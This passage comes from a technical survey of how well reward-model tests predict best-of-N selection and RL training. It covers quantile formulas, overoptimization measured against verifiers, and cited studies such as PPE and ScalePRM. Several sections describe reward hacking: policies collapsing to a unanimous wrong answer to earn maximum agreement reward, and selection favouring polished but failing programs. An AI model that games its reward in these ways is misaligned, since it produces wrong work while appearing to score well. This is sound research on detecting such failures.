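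The formula uses only the order of the scores, so doubling every score or stretching the top of the scale leaves V_N unchanged. Policy training also depends on the size of the gaps between scores, which is why a reward model that ranks perfectly can still provide a poor training signal.

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, reach an equivalent result through the ROC curve. This curve plots the share of right answers above a score threshold against the share of wrong answers above it, for every threshold. The area under it is A. They prove that, on a single prompt, best-of-N accuracy at every N depends only on the base rate and this curve. As N grows, accuracy approaches mp / (mp + 1 − p), where p is the base rate and m is the curve's slope at the origin, where the threshold is so strict that almost no answers pass. If the policy is right 10% of the time and the curve starts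 with a slope of 9, accuracy levels off at 50%. The area under the rest of the curve does not affect this limit.

This is a good reason to report both measures. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) does so, using best-of-N accuracy as the main test of selection.

### Two reward models with the same pairwise accuracy

Suppose a policy has a base rate of 0.5 on some prompt, and two reward models score its answers.

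For reward model 1, Q(u) = u. The higher an answer ranks, the more likely it is to be right, and the very top answers are almost always right. The integral gives V_N = N/(N+1).

For reward model 2, Q is 1 between 5/12 and 11/12 and 0 elsewhere. This model ranks most of the wrong answers below all the right ones, but the top-scoring twelfth of all answers is wrong. Its pick passes when the highest quantile falls between 5/12 and 11/12, so V_N = (11/12)^N − (5/12)^N.

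Both reward models have V_2 = 2/3, so the N = 2 formula gives A = 5/6, or about 0.833. Counting directly gives the same value for reward model 2, because five sixths of the wrong answers are in the bottom group, below every right answer, and the other sixth are above every right answer.

| N | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.698 |
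| 4 | 0.800 | 0.676 |
| 8 | 0.889 | 0.498 |
| 16 | 0.941 | 0.249 |
| 32 | 0.970 | 0.062 |

Reward model 2 does best at N = 3. By N = 8 it is slightly worse than a random pick, and at N = 32 it almost always returns one of the wrong answers it overrates. The two models have the same expected pairwise accuracy on on-policy pairs, so collecting more of these pairs would not distinguish them.

Reward model 2 is an extreme case, but high pairwise accuracy doesn't rule out the same problem. Suppose a reward model ranks everything perfectly, except that it gives its highest scores to 1% of wrong answers. Its pairwise accuracy is 0.99, but with a base rate of 0.5, V_N peaks at 0.958 when N = 7, falls to 0.852 at N = 32, and is below 0.01 at N = 1,024.

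Even reward model 1, which never gets worse, improves more slowly than a perfect selector. Reward model 1's failure rate is 1/(N+1), so halving it takes about twice as many samples. The perfect selector's failure rate is (1−p)^N, which halves with every extra sample when p = 0.5. Yano and colleagues similarly derive that, for normally distributed scores, an imperfect reward model's failure rate falls roughly like a power of N, while a perfect selector's falls exponentially.

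### When the curve can turn down

The formula for V_N also gives the value of one more sample:

V_(N+1) − V_N = ∫ u^N (1−u) dQ(u)

The extra answer changes the pick only if it outscores the current leader. When it does, the chance that the pick is correct changes by the difference in Q between the two answers' quantiles. The factor u^N(1−u) is the probability that the leader is below u and the new answer is above it. This factor is largest at u = N/(N+1), so the effect of the 32nd extra sample depends mostly on how Q changes around the 97th percentile.

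Reward model 2 is an example. Its Q jumps up by 1 at 5/12 and down by 1 at 11/12. Going from two samples to three, the upward jump adds (5/12)² × 7/12 = 0.101 and the downward jump subtracts (11/12)² × 1/12 = 0.070, so the third sample helps. Going from three to four, the two terms are 0.042 and 0.064, so the fourth sample hurts.

If Q never falls, every term in the integral is positive or zero and V_N never falls. A best-of-N curve can therefore turn down only if the correctness-by-rank curve does. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that V_N can't have more turning points than Q. If Q rises to one peak and then falls, V_N also has a single peak, and a developer can safely stop at the first N where another sample doesn't help. The peak may be at N = 1, in which case selection never helps.

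Khalaf and colleagues earlier gave a condition for the best N by treating N as continuous and setting the derivative of V_N to zero. For reward model 2 the solution is 2.93, which rounds to 3. They also state a theorem that for any bounded true reward, the curve either moves in one direction or has exactly one turning point. This is too general, because the curve can turn more than once. If the top thousandth of reward model 2's ranking were all right answers, above the wrong answers it overrates, its curve would rise to 0.70 at N = 3, fall to about 0.06 near N = 50, and climb back to 0.63 at N = 1,000. Guaranteeing a single peak requires an assumption about Q, and with real reward models nobody knows the shape of Q in the top thousandth in advance.

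A fault at the very top of a reward model's ranking has almost no effect until N is large enough that the samples are likely to include a response from there. If two reward models have the same Q except in the top share δ of the ranking, their best-of-N curves differ by at most 1 − (1−δ)^N. For a fault in the top 0.1%, this bound is about 3 percentage points at N = 32 and 64 points at N = 1,024.

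This is why testing on a pool of K answers can't guarantee how a reward model will perform when N is larger than K. Consider a reward model whose curve rises steadily up to N = 32. If we change it so that one answer in 3,200, right or wrong, gets an enormous random score, the curve moves by at most one percentage point up to N = 32, which is too little for an ordinary benchmark to detect. With many thousands of samples, though, one of these answers will nearly always have the top score, so the pick is no more likely to be right than a random answer. Gui and colleagues prove that a change of this kind exists for any reward model and any K.

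Dorner and colleagues prove that results at small N can't in general predict results at large N, either for best-of-N or for rejection sampling, which keeps drawing answers until one scores above a threshold. For rejection sampling, any record of accuracy up to a given budget, however smooth, is consistent with one scoring function whose accuracy eventually falls to 0 and another whose accuracy rises to 1. Requiring an ROC curve that never becomes steeper rules out the fall to 0, but accuracy that is still rising at that budget could gain nothing more, eventually reach 1, or end up anywhere in between.

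### Why the top of a ranking goes wrong

Whether Q falls at the top depends on how right and wrong answers share the highest scores. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer with score s is right are the base-rate odds multiplied by a factor:

factor at s = (density of right answers at s) / (density of wrong answers at s)

If the factor grows without limit as s rises, Q tends to 1. If it settles at a value above 1, Q levels off. If it returns to 1, an extreme score carries no information and Q returns to the base rate. If it falls towards 0, the highest-scoring answers are almost all wrong.

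Gui and colleagues work out which of these happens when the score is the true quality plus a random error. Their main theorem assumes that quality is bounded, that no two scores tie, and that the error is independent of quality. With pass-or-fail labels, independence means that the scores of right answers have the same distribution as those of wrong answers, shifted upwards. The theorem also requires the upper tail of the error to have a regular shape.

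The table assumes a base rate of 0.5 and that a right answer is worth one extra point. A Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and fatter tails than a normal one. The power-law error is heavy-tailed. Its density falls with the fourth power of the error, so huge errors are rare but far more common than under a normal distribution. The last row drops the independence assumption.

| Error in the score | Factor at score 3 | Factor at score 10 | V_N as N grows |
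|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 12 | 13,000 | rises towards 1 |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | levels off at 0.73 |
| Power law | 5.1 | 1.5 | returns to 0.5 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones | 1.5 | 0.00000002 | falls to 0 |

A score of 10 requires an error of 9 if the answer is right and 10 if it is wrong. Under a normal distribution, an error of 10 is thousands of times less likely than an error of 9, so the answer is almost certainly right. Under the power law, the two errors are nearly equally likely, and at a score of 100, the required error of 99 for a right answer is only 1.04 times as likely as the error of 100 for a wrong one. The high score then mostly reflects an unusually large error.

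When errors are normally distributed, the failure rate keeps falling as N grows, but more slowly than any power of N. Developers can therefore exhaust their budget long before they get near the limit.

Gui and colleagues tested the theorem in simulations with N up to 512. The curves with normal errors kept rising, and those with Laplace errors never showed a clear decline. Student-t errors, a standard heavy-tailed family, produced downturns in every setting when the tails were heavy (2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom). With 30 degrees of freedom, which is close to normal, the curves were still rising at N = 512. Under the theorem, these curves must eventually return to the base rate, but the decline may start only at values of N too large to reach in practice.

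Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) had already proved the two outer cases in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, for a policy that accepts only answers scoring above a threshold. As the threshold rises, average quality returns to its starting level if the error is independent of quality and has a heavy enough tail compared with quality's. If the tails are light enough and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without limit. Laplace errors fall between these conditions. Gui and colleagues add that middle case and treat quality as bounded, which suits pass-or-fail tasks.

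Kwa and colleagues also examined the scores of two open reward models and found no good evidence of heavy tails in either. Starling 7B-alpha's scores on 16,000 texts generated by a Llama chat model looked approximately normal. The researchers took these results as a sign that the models' errors are light-tailed too, but acknowledged that the errors are probably not independent of quality.

That last assumption matters more than the tail. In the bottom row of the table, every distribution is normal, but selection still ends up picking only wrong answers. Gui and colleagues prove a general version, in which the spread of a normal error depends on quality. As N grows, selection converges on the level of quality with the widest spread of scores. If bad answers have the widest spread, the result is worse than a random pick. In one of their simulations of this case, the quality of the selected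 answer started to fall as N grew, even though the reward model's ranking accuracy was 0.828. A histogram of all the scores wouldn't reveal the problem, because it mixes right and wrong answers.

Yano and colleagues describe the same contest in terms of the best right answer and the best wrong one. A draw of N answers contains about Np right ones and N(1−p) wrong ones, and the pick passes if the highest score among the right ones beats the highest among the wrong ones. With normal scores, the highest of many draws is roughly the mean plus √(2 log N) standard deviations. At small N the group with the higher mean has the advantage, and at large N the group with the wider spread does. This gives four patterns:

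| | Right answers have the wider spread | Wrong answers have the wider spread |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers have the higher mean | rises throughout | rises, then falls |
| Wrong answers have the higher mean | falls, then rises | falls throughout |

When right answers have the higher mean and wrong ones the wider spread, the two maxima draw level at about:

N* = exp[ (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) ]

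Suppose the mean scores of right and wrong answers differ by 1, and the scores of right answers have a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5, N* is about 7 and pairwise accuracy is 0.71. If it is 1.25, N* is about 3,000 and pairwise accuracy is 0.73. A two-point difference in pairwise accuracy is easy to dismiss as noise, but here it accompanies a 400-fold difference in how many samples one can safely use. N* gives only the rough scale of the peak, especially when N* is small.

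To see which pattern real reward models follow, Yano and colleagues used six models from near the top of RewardBench 2 to score 10,000 stored answers for each of 2,878 problem-policy pairs in mathematics and code. Right answers had a higher mean score than wrong ones, but often a smaller variance. This combination can make a curve rise and then fall. It also casts doubt on the independence assumption, so the result for normal errors offers little reassurance. Even when wrong answers have the wider spread, however, the decline may not come at a practical N. On PPE's smaller pools, which stop at 32 answers, Gui and colleagues found bad upper tails only in code generation.

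Yano and colleagues also propose a way to stop sampling early without labels. It fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores so far, treats the higher one as the scores of right answers, and stops once the number of samples passes the estimated N*. With a reward model whose curves often fell, this improved accuracy on the affected problems and used fewer samples. The method depends on the higher-scoring group being the right answers, which scores alone can't confirm.

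### What an average error can guarantee

Average measures are still useful. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure a reward model by how often it disagrees with the true ranking on pairs of answers from the policy. They study the win rate, the chance that the selected answer is better than a fresh one from the policy. If the disagreement is small and the developer tunes N well, best-of-N is optimal, meaning that no other selection method can guarantee a better win rate from the same information.

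The condition on N matters because best-of-N can still get worse when N is too large, as Sriraman and Block confirm. They propose a modified selection rule whose guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows. On-policy pairwise accuracy can thus support using best-of-N in general, but a developer can't use it to choose N. Reward models 1 and 2 have the same on-policy pairwise accuracy, yet the best N is 3 for one and as large as possible for the other.

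Mean squared error, the average squared gap between the score and the true reward, has a similar weakness. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) construct cases in which the loss from best-of-N grows in proportion to √N times the typical size of the error. They put all the error on an answer that the policy produces about three times in N samples. Because the answer is rare, the reward model can overrate it badly without raising the average error much, but the answer still has a 95% chance of appearing among the N samples. These are worst cases, and Huang and colleagues also found that best-of-N with a well-tuned N is optimal for right-or-wrong tasks.

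### How far selection moves the policy

Training has no N, so researchers comparing it with best-of-N often measure selection strength by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead. This measures how different the new distribution of answers is from the policy's original one. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its original probability, averaged over answers from the new distribution, and it is zero if nothing has changed.

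For best-of-N, the quantile density gives the KL divergence directly. Selection makes an answer at quantile u more likely by a factor of N·u^(N−1). The average of log u over top picks is −1/N, so:

KL = log N + (N−1) × (−1/N) = log N − (N−1)/N

The formula uses the natural logarithm, so the divergence is in nats. It is 3.466 − 0.969 = 2.50 nats at N = 32 and 6.931 − 0.999 = 5.93 nats at N = 1,024. Sampling 32 times as many answers multiplies the divergence by only 2.4.

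The formula doesn't depend on the reward model's quality. At N = 32, reward models 1 and 2 both move the policy by 2.50 nats, but accuracy is 97% with one and 6% with the other. Keeping the divergence small in training doesn't guarantee a good result either. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward has a heavy upper tail, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average reward and almost no divergence from the original policy. When the heavy tail comes from errors in the reward model, these policies may be no better than the original in true quality.

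The formula is exact when the policy never gives the same answer twice and no two answers have the same score. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that in general it is only an upper bound, although researchers had long treated it as exact for every language model. The paper's simplest example is a policy with two equally likely answers. However large N is, selection can at most return the better answer every time, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit.

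They also prove that the formula is too high by at most 2N(N−1)δ, where δ is the probability of the policy's most likely answer. This bound guarantees an error below 0.01 nats only if δ is under about 1 in 200,000 at N = 32, or about 1 in 200 million at N = 1,024. A long worked solution to a maths problem can easily be that improbable, but a bare multiple-choice letter can't, and neither can a short program that the policy writes almost identically every time, as some policies did on MBPP-Plus. When the answers are single letters or short programs like these, the formula can greatly overstate how far selection has moved the policy.

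## Measuring overoptimization with a verifier as the true reward

As N grows, the average score of the top pick can only rise, because adding answers never lowers the highest score. If the share of picks that pass the verifier falls at the same time, the extra samples are making the picks worse on average. This is a case of overoptimization, in which stronger selection or training keeps raising the reward model's score while the gold reward falls. The gold reward is the signal researchers treat as the truth, and they must be able to compute it for many thousands of answers.

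### When the truth was another reward model

Human judgements are too expensive at that scale, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model instead. Their gold reward was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these pairs. They then optimised a policy against the smaller models, using best-of-N or PPO, and recorded the gold score as optimisation progressed.

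The gold score rose at first and later fell. For best-of-N, a simple formula described the change from the starting point:

gold gain = d(α − βd), with d = √KL

KL is the divergence from the original policy, α is the slope at the start, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. The curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β). For example, with α = 0.2 and β = 0.06, the gain peaks at 0.167 near N = 43 and falls to 0.131 by N = 1,024. For PPO, Gao and colleagues used d(α − β log d) instead.

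They chose the best-of-N formula from data up to N = 1,000, and its predictions held up in a new experiment up to N = 60,000. β shrank smoothly as the small reward models grew, so they could predict the peak gold score for a reward model of a given size. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. PPO used far more KL than best-of-N for the same improvement or decline, so equal KL doesn't mean equal optimisation across the two methods.

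### Replacing the stand-in with a verifier

A gold reward model, like a human annotator, may share a bias with the reward model under test. If both overrate long answers, selection raises both scores, so no overoptimization appears even if the answers get worse. Gao and colleagues' design makes a shared bias likely because they trained the small reward models on the gold model's labels. They acknowledge that reward models are substantially correlated, so their results might not transfer to real settings, and that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

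A verifier that only compares final answers doesn't share such biases. It also lets researchers test existing reward models without first training special ones on gold labels.

A pass-or-fail label doesn't capture differences in quality among the answers that pass, and the method works only for checkable tasks. The parabola also fits a pass rate less naturally, because it falls without limit as d grows, while a pass rate can't go below zero and may level off.

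A decline also means something different when the true reward is a verifier. In the older design, the small models were trained to imitate the gold model, so any shortfall was a failure to imitate it. A reward model for chatbots is trained to predict human preferences, not whether a program passes its tests. If it picks well-presented programs that fail, it may be reproducing its annotators' preferences quite accurately. The verifier can show that selection is making answers less correct, but not whether the reward model learned its training data badly or accurately learned preferences that differ from correctness.

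The early experiments on GSM8K avoid this ambiguity because Cobbe and colleagues used the same kind of answer check to label the training data and to grade the picks. Accuracy still declined once N passed about 400. At that N, selection has moved the policy by 5.0 nats, and the effect of one more sample depends mostly on answers around the 99.75th percentile of the ranking. They attributed the decline to a wide enough search eventually finding solutions that fool the reward model. They also suspected that the reward model used fairly coarse heuristics, because it worked well even when it was much smaller than the policy. They used N = 100 for most of their tests because it captured most of the benefit with modest compute.

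### γ, the area between two curves

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) applied the older design to mathematics, using answer correctness as the gold reward. They tested 14 existing reward models, nine that score a whole answer and five process reward models that score each step. Two policies, the maths specialist MetaMATH-Mistral-7B and the general-purpose Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each answered 500 MATH problems 1,024 times, so every reward model had over half a million answers to score per policy.

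Kim and colleagues tracked two gold rewards for the same top picks. One was accuracy. The other was the score from Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-Qwen-2.5-7B, a process reward model that they chose because it did best of the 14 at best-of-64. They fitted the parabola of Gao and colleagues to the gold curve f and to the curve g of the tested model's own scores, and reduced the two curves to one number:

γ = (area between f and g) / (area under f)

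If the score curve matches the gold curve everywhere, γ is 0. The table shows some of the results for MetaMATH-Mistral-7B.

| Reward model | γ from the gold reward model | γ from accuracy | Best-of-64 accuracy | Accuracy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-Qwen-2.5-7B | 0 | 0.416 | 56.2% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.307 | 0.457 | 52.8% | 30.2% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 0.510 | 0.598 | 46.0% | 29.4% |
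| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.663 | 0.752 | 39.4% | 28.8% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 0.720 | 0.782 | 37.8% | 27.2% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 0.777 | 0.801 | 35.6% | 29.2% |
| Beaver-7B-v2.0 | 0.971 | 0.970 | 29.6% | 26.8% |
| OASST-RM-Pythia-1.4B | 0.994 | 0.994 | 26.2% | 26.0% |

The two gold rewards rank the other 13 reward models in the same order, except for one swapped pair. This supports the older design fairly well, at least when the stand-in for the true reward is strong and the aim is only to rank reward models.

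The values differ more. The gold reward model gives a lower γ than accuracy does for 11 of the 13. The gap is largest for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model that, like the gold model, is built on a Qwen2.5 model. Shared errors would produce such a gap, but the comparison is only suggestive because the two gold rewards are on different scales. The gold model's own γ is 0 by construction, but it rises to 0.416 when accuracy is the gold reward (0.435 on Llama's answers). Its top pick out of 64 was wrong on 44% of the problems, and the older design would have treated its scores for those picks as the truth.

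Llama's answers can't confirm the comparison. For 12 of the 13 reward models, the γ from the gold reward model is 0.567 times the γ from accuracy, up to rounding. Two separate measurements would be very unlikely to differ by such a constant factor, so this looks like an error or a rescaling that the paper doesn't describe.

#### Does γ add anything to the top-pick test?

Kim and colleagues report that γ is strongly related to the results of best-of-64 and PPO. The r² between two quantities is the share of the variation in one that a straight-line fit on the other accounts for. In their results, r² between γ computed from accuracy and best-of-64 accuracy is 0.99 for MetaMATH-Mistral-7B and 0.95 for Llama.

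Such a close fit mainly shows that γ is nearly the same measure as best-of-64 accuracy. Both numbers come from the same policy's answers to the same 500 problems, and best-of-64 accuracy is in effect one point on the accuracy curve that goes into γ. A fairer test uses Gaokao-math, a set of 390 Chinese college entrance exam problems that were not used to compute γ. On that set, r² is 0.89 for MetaMATH-Mistral-7B.

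PPO is a harder test because it changes the policy. For the ten reward models that Kim and colleagues used to train MetaMATH-Mistral-7B, r² between γ and the trained policy's accuracy is 0.75. Best-of-64 accuracy predicts the trained policy's accuracy about as well (r² = 0.72) and needs a sixteenth of the samples. The trained policies' accuracies range only from 26.0% to 30.2%. On 500 problems, a score near 28% has a standard error of two percentage points, so noise could explain much of that range.

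#### How γ depends on the scale of the scores

A reward model's scores have no fixed unit or zero point, so the area between the two curves depends on how one puts them on a common scale. Gao and colleagues shifted each reward model's scores so that the original policy averaged zero, and rescaled the small models' scores to fit the gold model's preferences on held-out pairs. They still found no satisfactory formula for the small models' own score curves. Kim and colleagues fit the parabola to such curves too, but don't say how they scaled them. As written, their formula puts no upper limit on γ, because a gold curve that barely rises has almost no area under it. But the values of γ from accuracy all lie between 0.35 and 1.02, which suggests some further normalisation.

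The choice of scale matters because γ includes any gap between the curves, even if accuracy never falls. Suppose one reward model has an accuracy gain of 0.2d and a score gain of 0.4d. Both curves rise up to N = 1,024, so there is no overoptimization, but γ is 1. Suppose a second has a score gain of 0.2d and an accuracy gain of d(0.2 − 0.06d), the earlier example that peaks near N = 43. Its γ is 0.95, slightly better than the first model's, even though its accuracy falls after the peak. Halving the first model's scores would bring its γ to 0 without changing any of its picks.

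Fitting a parabola can also create a decline that isn't in the data. Reward model 1 from the theory section has an accuracy of N/(N+1), which always rises with N. A parabola through its gains at N = 8 and N = 1,024 peaks near N = 260 and then declines.

γ thus mixes real decline with differences in scale and with plain failure to improve on a random pick. Kim and colleagues themselves recommend it as a tool for checking benchmarks, not as a target, and used it to compare 16 designs for pair benchmarks. For detecting overoptimization in best-of-N, the score curve is unnecessary, because everyone knows in advance that it rises. The fall of the verified curve from its peak is enough.

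### Where the verified curve falls

Gui and colleagues measured that fall directly on PPE's stored pools. They paired each of 13 reward models with each of PPE's five benchmarks, which gave 65 cells, each covering all four policies. For each cell they computed the exact best-of-N curve and the tail excess, which is the share of right answers among the four highest-scoring answers minus the share among all 32. A negative tail excess means the top four are right less often than a random pick from the pool.

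The peak of a noisy curve is partly luck, so Gui and colleagues counted a downturn only if a 95% interval for the size of the fall was entirely above zero. They widened the interval to account for the search over N.

Six of the 65 cells had a negative tail excess, all of them on MBPP-Plus, the Python benchmark. No reward model had a negative tail excess on maths, science questions, general knowledge or instruction following. The table lists the six cells, with losses and gains in percentage points. The last column shows the gain from limiting N, as described below, measured on prompts that were not used to choose the limit.

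| Reward model on MBPP-Plus | Pairwise accuracy | Best N | Loss from best N to N = 32 | Gain from limiting N (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 0.537 | 2 | 5.9 | 5.9 (2.4 to 9.3) |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.514 | 2 | 4.3 | 3.9 (0.1 to 7.8) |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 0.477 | 1 | 7.6 | 7.6 (3.0 to 11.9) |
| InternLM2-1.8B-Reward | 0.464 | 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 (0.2 to 8.8) |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 0.452 | 1 | 17.1 | 17.1 (13.2 to 21.3) |
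| Starling-RM-7B | 0.387 | 1 | 16.5 | 16.5 (12.8 to 20.2) |

Eurus-RM-7B is the only one of the 65 cells that shows the textbook pattern of a rise followed by a clear fall. It peaks at N = 2 and drops 5.9 points by N = 32. The curves for Starling-RM-7B, InternLM2-7B-Reward and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward fall from the first extra sample, with no initial rise. Overoptimization is an odd word for these three because they tend to score wrong programs above right ones at every N, and more samples only give them more wrong programs to choose from.

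Gui and colleagues compared the failed programs that these reward models scored in the top eighth with other failed programs. The high-scoring ones were typically about 13% longer. They were also more likely to be valid Python, to define the function that the prompt asked for, to document it and to come with explanatory prose. They were less likely to contain repeated examples or test statements. These are correlations, so they don't prove that these features caused the high scores.

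The results also depend on which model wrote the programs. On MBPP-Plus, Eurus-RM-7B's top eighth was 13 points better than average for answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct but 12.7 points worse for answers from Claude 3 Haiku. The other five reward models in the table reverse in the same way. A developer therefore can't choose a safe N from the combined curve, because a reward model that looks mildly harmful on the mixture may be useful for one policy and very harmful for another.

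#### Limiting N

To test whether a developer could prevent the losses, Gui and colleagues split each cell's prompts into two halves. If the tail excess was negative on one half, they chose the best of eight values of N between 1 and 32 on that half and measured the effect on the other half. Otherwise they left N at 32. They then swapped the halves.

On the six bad cells, the limit raised accuracy by 9.2 points on average compared with N = 32. The average gain over all 65 cells was 0.85 points, almost all of it from these six. A softer rule, which picks at random from all 32 answers but favours high-ranked ones, did about as well on the six.

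The gains are large because the starting point was so bad. For the four reward models whose best N is 1, the ideal limit means returning the policy's first answer without using the reward model. After a correction for testing many cells, four of the six gains remained statistically significant. The exceptions were the gains for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and InternLM2-1.8B-Reward.

#### Pairwise accuracy as a warning sign

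In theory, a reward model can rank most pairs correctly and still put wrong answers at the top, which would be a reason to measure the top separately. PPE contains no clear example of this. All six bad cells have pairwise accuracies between 0.39 and 0.54, so an ordinary pairwise test on the same answers would also have detected the problem.

Gui and colleagues checked this by testing how well different measures predict where a limit on N would help. They split each cell in two, which made 130 cases, and in nine of them the limit brought a clear gain on the other half. The tail excess separated these nine from the rest with an AUC of 0.983. Pairwise accuracy had an AUC of 0.972, and the interval for the difference includes zero. The spread of the highest scores, which can be measured without labels, had an AUC of 0.355, worse than guessing.

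These numbers include too few failures, nearly all on one benchmark, to establish which measure is better, but they do weaken the case for special tail measures on pools of this size. The curve is still useful because it shows how much accuracy a developer loses at a given N, which pairwise accuracy doesn't.

#### Declines in mathematics

Gui and colleagues found no such problem in maths, even with larger pools of answers. They sampled 256 answers per problem from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 MATH problems and on GSM8K, and scored them with four reward models. None of the eight curves, one for each reward model on each dataset, had a statistically supported decline. Such a decline appeared only when they altered the text given to the reward model.

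Other reward models do get worse on maths. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentV-RL*, proposed a reward model that checks solutions with the help of code and compared it with ten existing ones at N = 32, 64 and 128. Two of the ten, both process reward models from the EurusPRM family, declined steadily:

| Reward model | MATH, N = 32 / 64 / 128 | GSM8K, N = 32 / 64 / 128 |
|---|---|---|
| EurusPRM-Stage1 | 38.8% / 36.0% / 33.8% | 70.0% / 66.3% / 62.5% |
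| EurusPRM-Stage2 | 36.0% / 31.8% / 31.0% | 66.0% / 62.1% / 57.5% |

Zhang and colleagues give no error margins, but GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, and drops of 7.5 and 8.5 points are far too large to be due to chance in the choice of problems. Both models also declined on a set of Chinese exam questions. They improved on the AIME 2024 competition problems, but that set has only 30 problems, and each increase came from solving one more problem. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, by contrast, rose from 65.2% at N = 32 to 70.2% at N = 128 on MATH, and from 94.5% to 95.4% on GSM8K.

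These results start at N = 32, so we can't tell whether the EurusPRM models were ever better than a random pick. They do show that declines under a verifier aren't limited to code. The 13 reward models in the PPE study all score whole answers, so the absence of maths failures there is weak evidence about models that score each step.

### Verified accuracy while a policy trains

Best-of-N chooses among answers that the original policy already produces. Training can lead the policy to answers it would almost never have given before, so one might expect worse overoptimization. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) describes how training on a reward model typically goes. It can raise the ground-truth reward faster than training on the ground truth itself, at least in the first few passes through the data. With long enough training, however, the ground-truth reward levels off sooner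 and may fall.

In mathematics, the clearest collapse came from a reward with no learned model. *ScalePRM* (2025) sampled 16 solutions per problem and rewarded agreement with the most common answer. At first the policy improved about as much as one trained on the correct answers. After 150 steps it collapsed, having learned to give the same wrong answer every time, which earned the maximum reward. Majority voting is a strong baseline for selecting among a fixed policy's answers, but here training could change the answers to increase agreement.

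The same researchers had more success with a learned reward model that writes out the reasons for its judgment of each step. A policy trained on it averaged 41.1% on MATH and two years of AIME problems, compared with 38% for a policy trained directly on the verifier's output. Each AIME set has 30 problems, so one more or one fewer correct answer can move that average by about a point.

Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, made a similar comparison by training a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The language model's accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose from 37.2% to 50.4% when the reward was for exactly matching the correct answer, to 51.4% with an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward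 model, and to 53.8% with their own reward model, which reads a few example pairs before scoring.

A learned reward model could be a better training signal than the verifier because its scores are graded. If all the sampled answers to a problem are wrong, the verifier gives them equal rewards and GRPO learns nothing from them, while a reward model may still score the closest one highest. But the differences here are small. A second version of the new reward model, with one training setting changed, correlated almost as well with correctness before training (0.685 against 0.691) but led to only 50.2%. Hong and colleagues also describe these percentages as the highest each policy reached. A maximum can't reveal overoptimization, for the same reason that the maximum of a best-of-N curve can't.

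A better way to look for a decline is to check accuracy throughout training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) does this for a policy that learned from a judge model with no access to the correct answers. At every step, the researchers used the answer key to label 256 of the policy's samples, without showing the judge those labels. The policy's accuracy rose along with that of a policy trained on the answer key. Its answers to MATH problems also grew from 837 to about 1,050 tokens on average. The researchers attribute this growth to learning rather than to the policy exploiting a judge's bias toward length, because the policy trained on the answer key wrote longer answers too.

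They also trained a policy on random rewards. From step 20 onward, its training accuracy was only 2 to 5 points below that of the other policies. Of the MATH problems that the original policy had failed in all four attempts, the policy trained on the judge solved 31, but it lost 15 others. The policy trained on the answer key solved 32 and lost 12, and the one trained on random rewards solved 25 and lost 22. Most of the newly solved problems would therefore have been solved without any useful reward, and mild overoptimization would be hard to see in a run like this.

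## Correlation studies: does the test predict how trained models turn out?

A policy can improve in training even with random rewards, so one successful training run is poor evidence that the reward model was good. Correlation studies instead compare several reward models. Researchers score each one on a test, use it to select answers or to train a copy of the same policy, and check whether higher-scoring reward models gave better results.

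These studies usually summarise the outcome as a correlation. Pearson's r is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear relation. Spearman's correlation is Pearson's r computed on ranks instead of values. The sample size is the number of reward models, however many prompts or votes went into each point. Because training a policy is expensive, there are often ten points or fewer, and a correlation from so few points can be far from the true value.

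### Ten reward models with known faults

In a study presented at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations, Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They controlled how faulty each one was by flipping a different share of the preference labels in its training data. They used each model in turn as the gold reward and tested the other nine against it, which gave 90 combinations. The policy was also Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and they optimised it against every reward model with best-of-N and with PPO.

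They measured the outcome as a share of the improvement that the gold reward itself would have produced:

share of gain = (gold reward with the tested model − gold reward at the start) / (gold reward with the gold model − gold reward at the start)

If the gold reward starts at 2, reaches 6 when the policy optimises it directly, and reaches 5 when the policy optimises the tested model, the share is 0.75.

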